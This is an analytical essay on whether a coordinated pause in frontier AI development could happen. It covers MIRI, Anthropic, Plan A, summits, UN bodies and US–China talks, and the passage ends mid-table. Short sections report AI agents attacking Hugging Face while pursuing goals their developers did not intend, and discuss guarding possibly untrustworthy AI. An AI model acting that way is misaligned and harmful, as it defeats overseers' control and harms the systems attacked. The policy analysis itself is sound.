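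A pessimist puts the risk at 90% and thinks a halt would cut it to 10%, but that a testing law would cut it only to 89%, because tests can't repair systems that nobody understands. Weighted by each policy's chance of being adopted, the expected reduction is now 0.8 points for the halt and 0.2 for the law. The moderate and the pessimist agree about the politics, but each would be wrong to follow the other's advice. When MIRI's critics call a halt a lost cause, they are often disagreeing about alignment as well.

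MIRI can also answer that it isn't asking anyone to halt today. An Off Switch would be useful even to officials who think talk of extinction is nonsense, because the same monitoring would help keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. That makes it an easier request than a moratorium, though still a difficult one.

Another reply is that demanding a pause can help people who want weaker measures, because an extreme demand makes a smaller one look reasonable. One reader of Leahy and Alfour's post mentioned this "radical flank effect". Leahy and Alfour themselves complained that ARC, a research group that promoted scaling policies, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The call for a moratorium therefore seems to have helped sell a policy that Leahy and Alfour disliked. The effect is more useful to someone who wants testing laws than to someone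 who thinks only a halt will do.

### Anthropic's option to slow down

Anthropic set out a version of the second position on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It begins with evidence from inside the company. In May, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

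They also tested whether Claude could choose what to try next. They collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked various models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. The test favoured the models because it used moments when people had gone wrong. At other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark conclude that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and may never arrive, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

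Favaro and Clark write that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, but warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. So they want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development while society and alignment research catch up. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to settle in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Favaro and Clark note that arms-control regimes took decades to build, and think AI doesn't allow that much time.

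Anthropic committed to researching these systems, helping build them, and bringing policymakers and other AI companies together to discuss them. It also wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic had abandoned an actual promise less than four months earlier. But the statement is consistent with the company's stated reason for abandoning that promise, which was that pausing alone achieves little.

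Clark put the idea more simply on CNN, comparing the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Someone can want the ability to pause without wanting a pause, so this position appeals to people who would never join a PauseAI protest.

The proposal didn't appeal to everyone. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Statement* (2026), pointed out that it had called for a similar pause in 2023 and that nobody had listened. The Straits Times reported that White House officials and people in the industry regarded Anthropic's warnings as a way of slowing its rivals. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research to dispute the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the group is right, the strongest reason for wanting a way to pause disappears, though a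 government might still want one to deal with AI that helps criminals attack computer networks.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It says that industry, government and society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't exist.

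The statement asks only that the US government back international work on technical and institutional tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask the government to slow anything down, sign a treaty or set a compute cap, and it does not specify who would use the tools or when.

People with different views could therefore sign it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to slow it down. Sutskever warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that everyone else knows it. He also wanted the laboratories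 to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Leahy and Alfour had asked for something like this in 2023, when they urged people inside the companies to state their fears openly. The large number of signatures suggests that concern inside the companies was wider than employees' public statements had shown. But the signatories endorsed a much weaker proposal than a halt, so the number doesn't show how many would support one. Their signatures also don't bind their employers.

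### Plan A

The most detailed account of how such tools might be used, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, also appeared in July. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended either in human extinction or in a few people holding irreversible power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks should happen, with the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in a single year.

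In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the next president proposes joint regulation to China. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The authors think the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate.

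Plan A paces AI development until the mid-2030s, when AI systems have reached the level of the best human experts, and then pauses it. During the pause, the two countries put enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment, under heavy guard in case they prove untrustworthy. The countries resume development only when they are confident they can go further safely. If they never solve alignment, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely.

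Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, list four principles behind the plan. The first is to buy time. The second is for companies to publish how they train their models and what research they are doing, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices. The third is to spread access to AI widely, so that no company or government has it to itself. The fourth is to prepare for the agreement collapsing. The world would keep making chips during a slowdown, so a renewed race could use all of them at once and go even faster than the original. Kokotajlo therefore wants the agreement to provide for destroying the data centres built under it if it collapses.

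Alexander gives several reasons not to stop permanently. Treaties break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could use them to reach a decisive advantage, though the authors think this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also gradually make dangerous systems cheaper to train, until inspectors could no longer find everyone able to train them. He also worries, as he did in *Pause For Thought*, about engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

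Soares would rather stop AI development than follow Plan A. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him calling the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, while doubting that it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and continue when they should back away. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down completely, which the scenario calls Plan S. In an online discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project conceded that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than its own. The two sides disagree about how long a pause should last and what to do during it, but for the next few years they want to build much the same things.

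Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. Its authors also think it's unlikely, and put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

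The timetable seems a bigger problem than the leaders' characters. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but in the scenario a president carries out the plan in 2029. If that estimate is right, the two governments would be trying to slow AI research that was already running without human researchers.

### Plans for different amounts of political will

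The letter A comes from the scheme in *Plans A, B, C, and D* (2025) by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research and a co-author of *AI 2040*. Greenblatt sorts plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will there is to carry them out.

- Plan A needs enough will for a strong international agreement.
- Plan B is for a world where that is missing but the US government is prepared to protect an American lead and allow time for safety work.
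- Plan C relies on the leading company being willing to spend its own lead on safety, without much help from government.
- Plan D is for a company that isn't willing, where a small number of concerned employees do what they can with limited resources.

*AI 2040* uses the same letters a little differently. In Mowshowitz's summary, its Plan B is to sabotage other countries' projects to gain time, and its Plan D is an outright race to superintelligence. He thinks the world is still mostly on Plan D.

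The scheme is useful because a planner doesn't get to choose how much political will there is. MIRI's paper compares courses that a government might adopt, whereas Greenblatt's plans are for a researcher or an official to follow in whatever circumstances they face. Assuming no pause means dropping Plan A and preparing for the rest. Someone who thinks Plan D is by far the most likely might lose little by doing that. But some work is useful under several plans. For example, methods for getting useful research out of a possibly untrustworthy AI system would help the handful of employees in Plan D, and Plan A relies on the same methods during its pause.

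*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues for preparing this way, so that a plan can still work if several parts fail. It praises Barnett and Scher's plan as the broadest yet published, because they look for a good outcome in each of four possible futures, not only the one they want. The drawback is that a small field can't prepare for everything well.

### Tools that nobody uses

Governments might never use the tools built for a pause. A government with good monitoring equipment and a draft agreement could still decide that the evidence was unclear or that its lead was too valuable to give up. The tools might even do harm if they reassured people that it was safe to go faster.

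Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause gives the objection some weight. Rivals were part of the problem, but the company's capability tests had also given ambiguous results. An international system could solve the problem of rivals, but it would face the same ambiguity, and two governments suspicious of each other would have to interpret the results.

Alexander replies by citing the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Having a plan ready matters here because, Alexander reports, the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare. Suppose an accident made Washington and Beijing willing to stop, but only for a year. If engineers began work after the accident, the governments might well change their minds before the equipment was working. Doing most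 of the engineering beforehand would let them install it while they still agreed.

Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Two governments could easily afford this, but the charities that fund much of AI safety research could not, so a government or an industry would have to choose to fund it.

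Keeping a pause in the plan might also make sense because many of the tools for a pause would be useful without one. Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use, say, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. Each could slow a race or expose a dangerous project without any deal with China. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly.

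None of this gives a government a reason to pause once it is able to. Favaro and Clark's questions about what triggers a pause and who adjudicates are therefore as urgent as the engineering. They are also easier to settle before a crisis, because neither side yet knows whose training run the rules would stop.

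## What open letters and international meetings have produced since 2023

Open letters calling for a halt have collected more than 165,000 signatures since March 2023, and governments have held four AI summits and a series of United Nations meetings. None of this has produced an agreed limit on how capable an AI system anyone may build. People who plan on the assumption that there will be no pause usually cite this record. Whether it makes a future pause unlikely depends on what the letters asked for and what the governments met to discuss.

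### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, on 14 March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If companies couldn't arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

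The organisers took part of their argument from OpenAI, which had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast the computing power used to build new models grows. They replied in the letter that this time had come.

Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 early signatories to the open letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed, and the total later reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Two months after the letter, all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but specified no action for them to take.

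No laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google disclosed that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, though the letter had asked companies to stop this kind of work. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July and Meta released Llama 2, but neither was more powerful than GPT-4, so the proposed pause would have allowed both. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter appeared. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so OpenAI may have come close to doing what the letter asked without agreeing to it.

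*Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which most participants thought the six-month pause proposed in the open letter would achieve little, because companies would need longer than that to prepare for their next big training run anyway. They also feared a "compute overhang", a sudden jump in AI capabilities if companies all began using better chips at once when the pause ended. Those who had signed the letter saw it as a compromise between positions they liked better.

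This makes the letter a poor test of whether companies would accept a well-designed pause. It set up no inspections, and it asked each company to trust that the others would stop. Still, companies that wouldn't agree to a six-month pause that might hardly have delayed them are unlikely to volunteer for one lasting several years. The letter's fallback request, a government moratorium, is more informative about governments, since the signatories made it openly and no government imposed one. In July 2023 the White House instead obtained voluntary promises from seven companies on testing and security.

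### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's second large campaign, the Statement on Superintelligence, asked for more than its first. Released on 22 October 2025, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It sets no end date or compute threshold, and it doesn't specify who would impose the ban or decide when scientists had reached consensus.

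The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, they included eight Nobel laureates and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, but the heads of those companies did not. The letter has since gathered 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

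Over the next six months the leading companies moved further from what the signatories wanted. Six days after the release, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November Microsoft announced a team to work on superintelligence, and Google and Anthropic released new flagship models. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

None of those releases breached the Statement, because none of the models was superintelligent. It is hard for a company to break or obey a ban on something that doesn't yet exist, so the Statement's effect has to be judged by whether governments legislate. Neither the United States nor China has enacted such a ban. The Statement showed that support for one had spread well beyond researchers, but it gave officials little to negotiate over, because they would first have to define superintelligence and agree how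 close to it a company could safely go.

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park seven months after the 2023 letter. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said a week earlier that the country would not rush to regulate. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. None of the texts issued at the four summits is legally binding.

| Summit | Signatories | Main commitments | Who stayed out | Limits on development |
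|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Identify shared risks from frontier AI and study them together | No major AI power | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | Governments: link their safety institutes and work on shared risk thresholds. Companies: publish safety frameworks | China signed neither government text | Voluntary, by each company's own thresholds |
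| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | United States, United Kingdom | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China | Spread access to AI and its benefits | No major AI power | None |

At Bletchley, the United States and China both accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the danger, and the summit led to an international scientific report that Bengio chaired. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, and several companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

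The Seoul summit came nearest to a pause. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, under which it might carry on if close rivals had weak protections, is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording.

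The ministers at Seoul also agreed to work on shared thresholds and to have proposals ready for the next summit. Common thresholds would have given governments a basis for a joint limit. But France renamed the next summit the AI Action Summit, and the Paris statement concentrated on access, jobs and energy use. This is better evidence that a pause will not happen than the lack of a treaty, because governments had begun work on a modest first step towards limits and then dropped it.

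The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. So a government could refuse to sign because it wanted less done about the risks or because it wanted more. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

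In New Delhi the number of signatories rose to 88, three times as many as at Bletchley, and the United States rejoined them. India had called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and wanted to talk mainly about what AI could do for poorer countries. Frontier companies voluntarily committed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Catastrophe received less attention than at Bletchley, partly because many of the new participants have no frontier developers to restrain and are more worried about being left out.

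### The United Nations and the Paris Call

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, and a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to inform it. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres said that an experiment on the world's societies was under way "without a plan and without consent", according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

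Neither body can order a company or a state to do anything. The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. A pause imposed through the United Nations would therefore still need both governments to accept it.

On 16 September 2026, Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not reject a slowdown, but said that anyone who thinks development should slow when the risks become too great needs "more than good intentions".

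Five days later the panel published its first brief, on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face over the summer. In the accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, listed three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control. An AI system needs a goal its developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it do so. All three had now come together in a real system. The panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

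The panel did not call for a pause, but this doesn't show that its members oppose one. Its mandate covers only non-military AI and is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, makes no recommendations. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, and it gives no probability for a severe loss of control.

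On the same day, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, gives the number of countries behind it as 22, but that is the number of leaders who signed. They represent 20 countries, because two of them are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. Others joined, and by 25 September Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries. The United States and China were not among them.

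The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities crossed certain thresholds. A pause agreement would need most of these functions, but the leaders asked states only to explore creating the institution and did not say what states should do after convening.

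Guterres told the General Assembly the next day, 22 September, that leaders should "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", as Slodkowski (2026) reports in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*. Many headlines described this as a call for "responsible pacing" itself, but he was asking for preparations, much as *Pacing the Frontier* had in July, and he didn't propose a speed or name anyone to set it. He also called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, reports that he compared the task to the Cold War, when rivals built ways of avoiding misunderstanding and escalation. President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI, and Xi Jinping did not attend.

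On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, thought the week's proposals were too weak. He urged every country to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, and to bar companies from its market if they couldn't meet basic safety requirements. The countries behind the Call could threaten to close their markets to such companies without waiting for the United States or China to sign, but their text doesn't include this threat.

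French President Emmanuel Macron held the most recent of these meetings on 9 November. Nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta and China did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

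In the Paris text, developers promised to build fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down their own models, including during training and internal use, with "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" given as examples. They did not promise to use these mechanisms in any particular circumstances. At Seoul in 2024, companies had said, at least in principle, when they would stop, but had not committed to building any means of doing so. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris declaration was too weak. The declaration still contained no shared limit on risk, two and a half years after ministers had promised to work on one.

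### A negotiation that nobody has tried

The public record shows no negotiations over a pause at these meetings. No government is known to have proposed a draft, offered a concession or turned one down. The hosts had invited participants to discuss shared risks, investment, access or standards, and the participants mostly reached agreement on those.

A failed negotiation over a pause would reveal more than the summits have. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections and penalties it could not veto while the United States still had atomic bombs, and the United States would not give up its bombs before those controls were in place. The talks produced no treaty, but they showed what the two sides disagreed about and what a later proposal would have to change. After three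 years of AI summits, nobody can say whether Washington and Beijing would disagree over inspections, the length of a pause or the idea of pausing at all.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the two kinds of evidence should count. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that a pause is reachable, meaning that the governments that matter would accept one on the right terms. Even if a pause were reachable, most summits would probably leave limits off the agenda, say 80% of them, compared with 95% if it were not. One summit without limits on its agenda should then lower the planner's estimate from 20% to about 17%. Four such summits would lower it to about 11% if they were independent. They aren't, since each host starts from the previous text and invites many of the same officials, so the right figure is between 11% and 17%.

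If the two governments had seriously negotiated and failed, the estimate that a pause is reachable would fall from 20% to about 7%. Failure would be certain if a pause were unreachable, and might happen 30% of the time if it were reachable, because first attempts often go wrong. That one failure would count for more than all four summits together, but nobody has evidence of this kind.

The choice of agenda is still evidence about whether the United States and China would accept limits. The hosts knew that a pause had been proposed, because the 2023 letter had asked for a government moratorium months before Bletchley and its organisers kept campaigning through all four summits. Hosts want a text that their most important guests will sign, so the most likely reason four in a row left limits out is that they expected the United States, China or both to refuse. The evidence is indirect because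 neither government hosted a summit, but diplomats usually consult other governments before drafting a text.

The Call of September 2026 is harder for supporters of a pause to explain away. Its signatories had just seen AI agents break into a company's systems. The declaration was non-binding, most signatories had no frontier company of their own to protect, and the two governments most likely to object hadn't signed. They could have asked for a halt with almost nothing to lose, but they asked instead for testing, standards and a possible institution. They left the text open for others to endorse, and may have kept it mild to attract more governments. Leaders who want a pause may also reasonably start with the institution that could verify it. Still, a defender of the no-pause assumption can fairly reply that leaders who badly wanted a halt would have mentioned one.

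Demand has also changed over time. In February 2026 governments in New Delhi were discussing access and benefits, and by September some of the same governments were discussing loss of control, verification and capability thresholds. A planner who had projected the trend from Bletchley to New Delhi would have missed that change. The agenda can shift within seven months, although the later texts still contain no limits and so don't show that a pause is near.

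The record therefore justifies a lower estimate of the chance of a coordinated pause, though not one close to zero. It is better evidence for the weak form of the no-pause assumption than for the strong form. Institutions that took from 2023 to 2026 to get as far as the word "explore" are unlikely to produce a treaty in the year or two that may remain before AI can automate AI research. The evidence for the strong form is weaker because the governments whose consent a pause would need have not yet responded to a concrete proposal.

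## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. His proposals included a shared speed limit on AI progress for the United States and China. Officials from both countries responded within two days. Their responses are also relevant to whether either country would agree to a pause, because a government that won't slow down is unlikely to stop.

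### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement.

They didn't all endorse the same thing. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before acting on safety, but he wanted the US government's help with a coordinated slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he also tried flattery, suggesting that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

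Until then, a planner could reasonably have expected the leading companies to fight any limit on their work, but now most of them were asking for one, at least in public. The main exception was Nvidia, whose chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers, so it has more to lose from a slowdown than a laboratory that expects to keep its lead.

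### Trump's answer

Trump refused. On 14 September he wrote on social media that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same day he phoned Huang, who was speaking on stage, and told the audience that the alarm was a hoax and that nothing Amodei had written would stop American progress. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

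David Sacks, who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, accused Amodei of trying to write rules that would hold back newer competitors. He wrote that a company whose unreleased models were frightening enough should slow down and stop pretending to need anyone's permission. This ignores the companies' stated reason for wanting coordination, that whoever slows down alone loses ground. Sacks also pointed out that a company whose product enabled a major cyberattack would face enormous liability, and so had a selfish reason to be careful. That may be true, but it is a weak reason for a government to refuse to help.

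Trump would not slow the whole AI industry, but his administration was willing to stop particular models it thought dangerous. In June it had blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law, since the United States has no safety law specific to AI.

Congress was unlikely to overrule Trump. Its members were divided over AI and had no firm plans, although some were discussing a ban on superintelligence. European governments did not ask for a halt either, even in the call that Finland and Norway launched a week later.

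### China's answer

Forlini writes that both Trump and Xi rejected a slowdown. The evidence for Xi is much weaker than for Trump, because it consists of a remark by Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who was answering a different question. According to *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, a reporter had asked Guo about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper sound global governance of AI. He was objecting to the description of China as a threat, and did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

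Chinese state media were more hostile to the proposal itself. The analysts whom Global Times interviewed called it an attempt to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that testing and audits would slow the leaders less than their competitors, because an established company can more easily afford them. The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's plans to sell shares and its huge purchases of computing power, which didn't look like the behaviour of a company that wanted to slow down. (Anthropic announced the delay to its next model's training more than two months later.)

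Some analysts outside the state media were just as suspicious. Forlini quotes a professor at the University of Hong Kong who saw the essay as an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that he would set China's pace without asking Washington.

But Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy at DGA, thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. He thought any agreement was a long way off because the two governments had not even settled which models to test, how to test them, or what part the state should play. Xi might want to discuss safety and still refuse to slow down, but Triolo's account suggests that China's position in September was less settled than the term "fear-mongering" implies.

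### Who gains from a shared speed limit

American officials worry most about losing their lead. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Three days before Amodei's essay appeared, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won. Bessent also leads the American side in the AI talks with China, so the official who would have to negotiate a slowdown sees falling behind as the biggest risk.

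Chinese critics have the opposite worry, that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. Whether it would do so depends on the kind of limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best American model scores 100 on a capability scale and improves by 2 points a month, while the best Chinese model scores 84 and improves by 3, because following is easier than leading. Without an agreement, China catches up in 16 months.

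If both countries accept a speed limit of 1 point a month, the gap stays at 16 points for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree instead on a ceiling of 110 points, the United States reaches it in 5 months and China in about 9, after which they are equal.

A Chinese government that believes it is catching up therefore has good reason to refuse a speed limit, but might accept a ceiling. An American government that wants to keep its lead should prefer the speed limit. Amodei proposed a speed limit for both countries along with continued controls on chip sales to China, which is about the least attractive combination for Beijing. Plan A in *AI 2040* relies on a shared ceiling.

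Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. A speed limit that both countries obeyed would preserve that lead. Wanting to stay ahead is a good reason to refuse to slow down alone or to refuse a ceiling, but it isn't a reason to refuse a shared speed limit unless he expects China to cheat. Amodei similarly wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

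The conclusion changes if China is falling behind. A Chinese model that improved by only 1 point a month would lose ground without an agreement, so a speed limit would help China. Amodei's critic in Hong Kong thinks the gap is shrinking, but Bessent has said that China's own chips are probably many years behind. The beliefs of Xi's advisers matter most for a negotiation, and they have not published them.

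### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the restrictions during the autumn. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further limit China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the best chip China could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200.

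U.S. export controls on chips make it harder to agree on a slowdown. They support the Chinese view that Americans want to contain China and are using safety as a pretext. If both countries slowed down for two years but only the United States could keep buying the best chips, it would be in a much stronger position when the agreement ended. China would have to trust the agreement to last, or insist on changes to the controls before signing.

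The United States also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. In response, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 16 November that AI belonged to all humanity, and that countries shouldn't divide it along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

But export controls also give the United States something to offer. The American think tank CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls. In principle, the United States could relax some of its restrictions in return for limits that inspectors could check. American officials would have to give up part of the advantage they are trying to protect. Bessent showed no interest in doing that when he praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips in November.

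The offer may also lose value over time. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. If it succeeds, access to American chips will matter less to Beijing, and the US may no longer be able to trade it for a slowdown.

### What anyone has promised

American and Chinese leaders, and the American companies, reached several agreements between late September and late November.

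| Step | Who agreed | What they undertook | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, 25–26 September | US and Chinese governments | To exchange views on risks and benefits, next in November | The staff and the intended result |
| Incident channel, 25–26 September | US and Chinese governments | To set up a direct line for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what follows an alert |
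| White House Accord, 29 September | Trump and six US companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Penalties, and any limit on speed |
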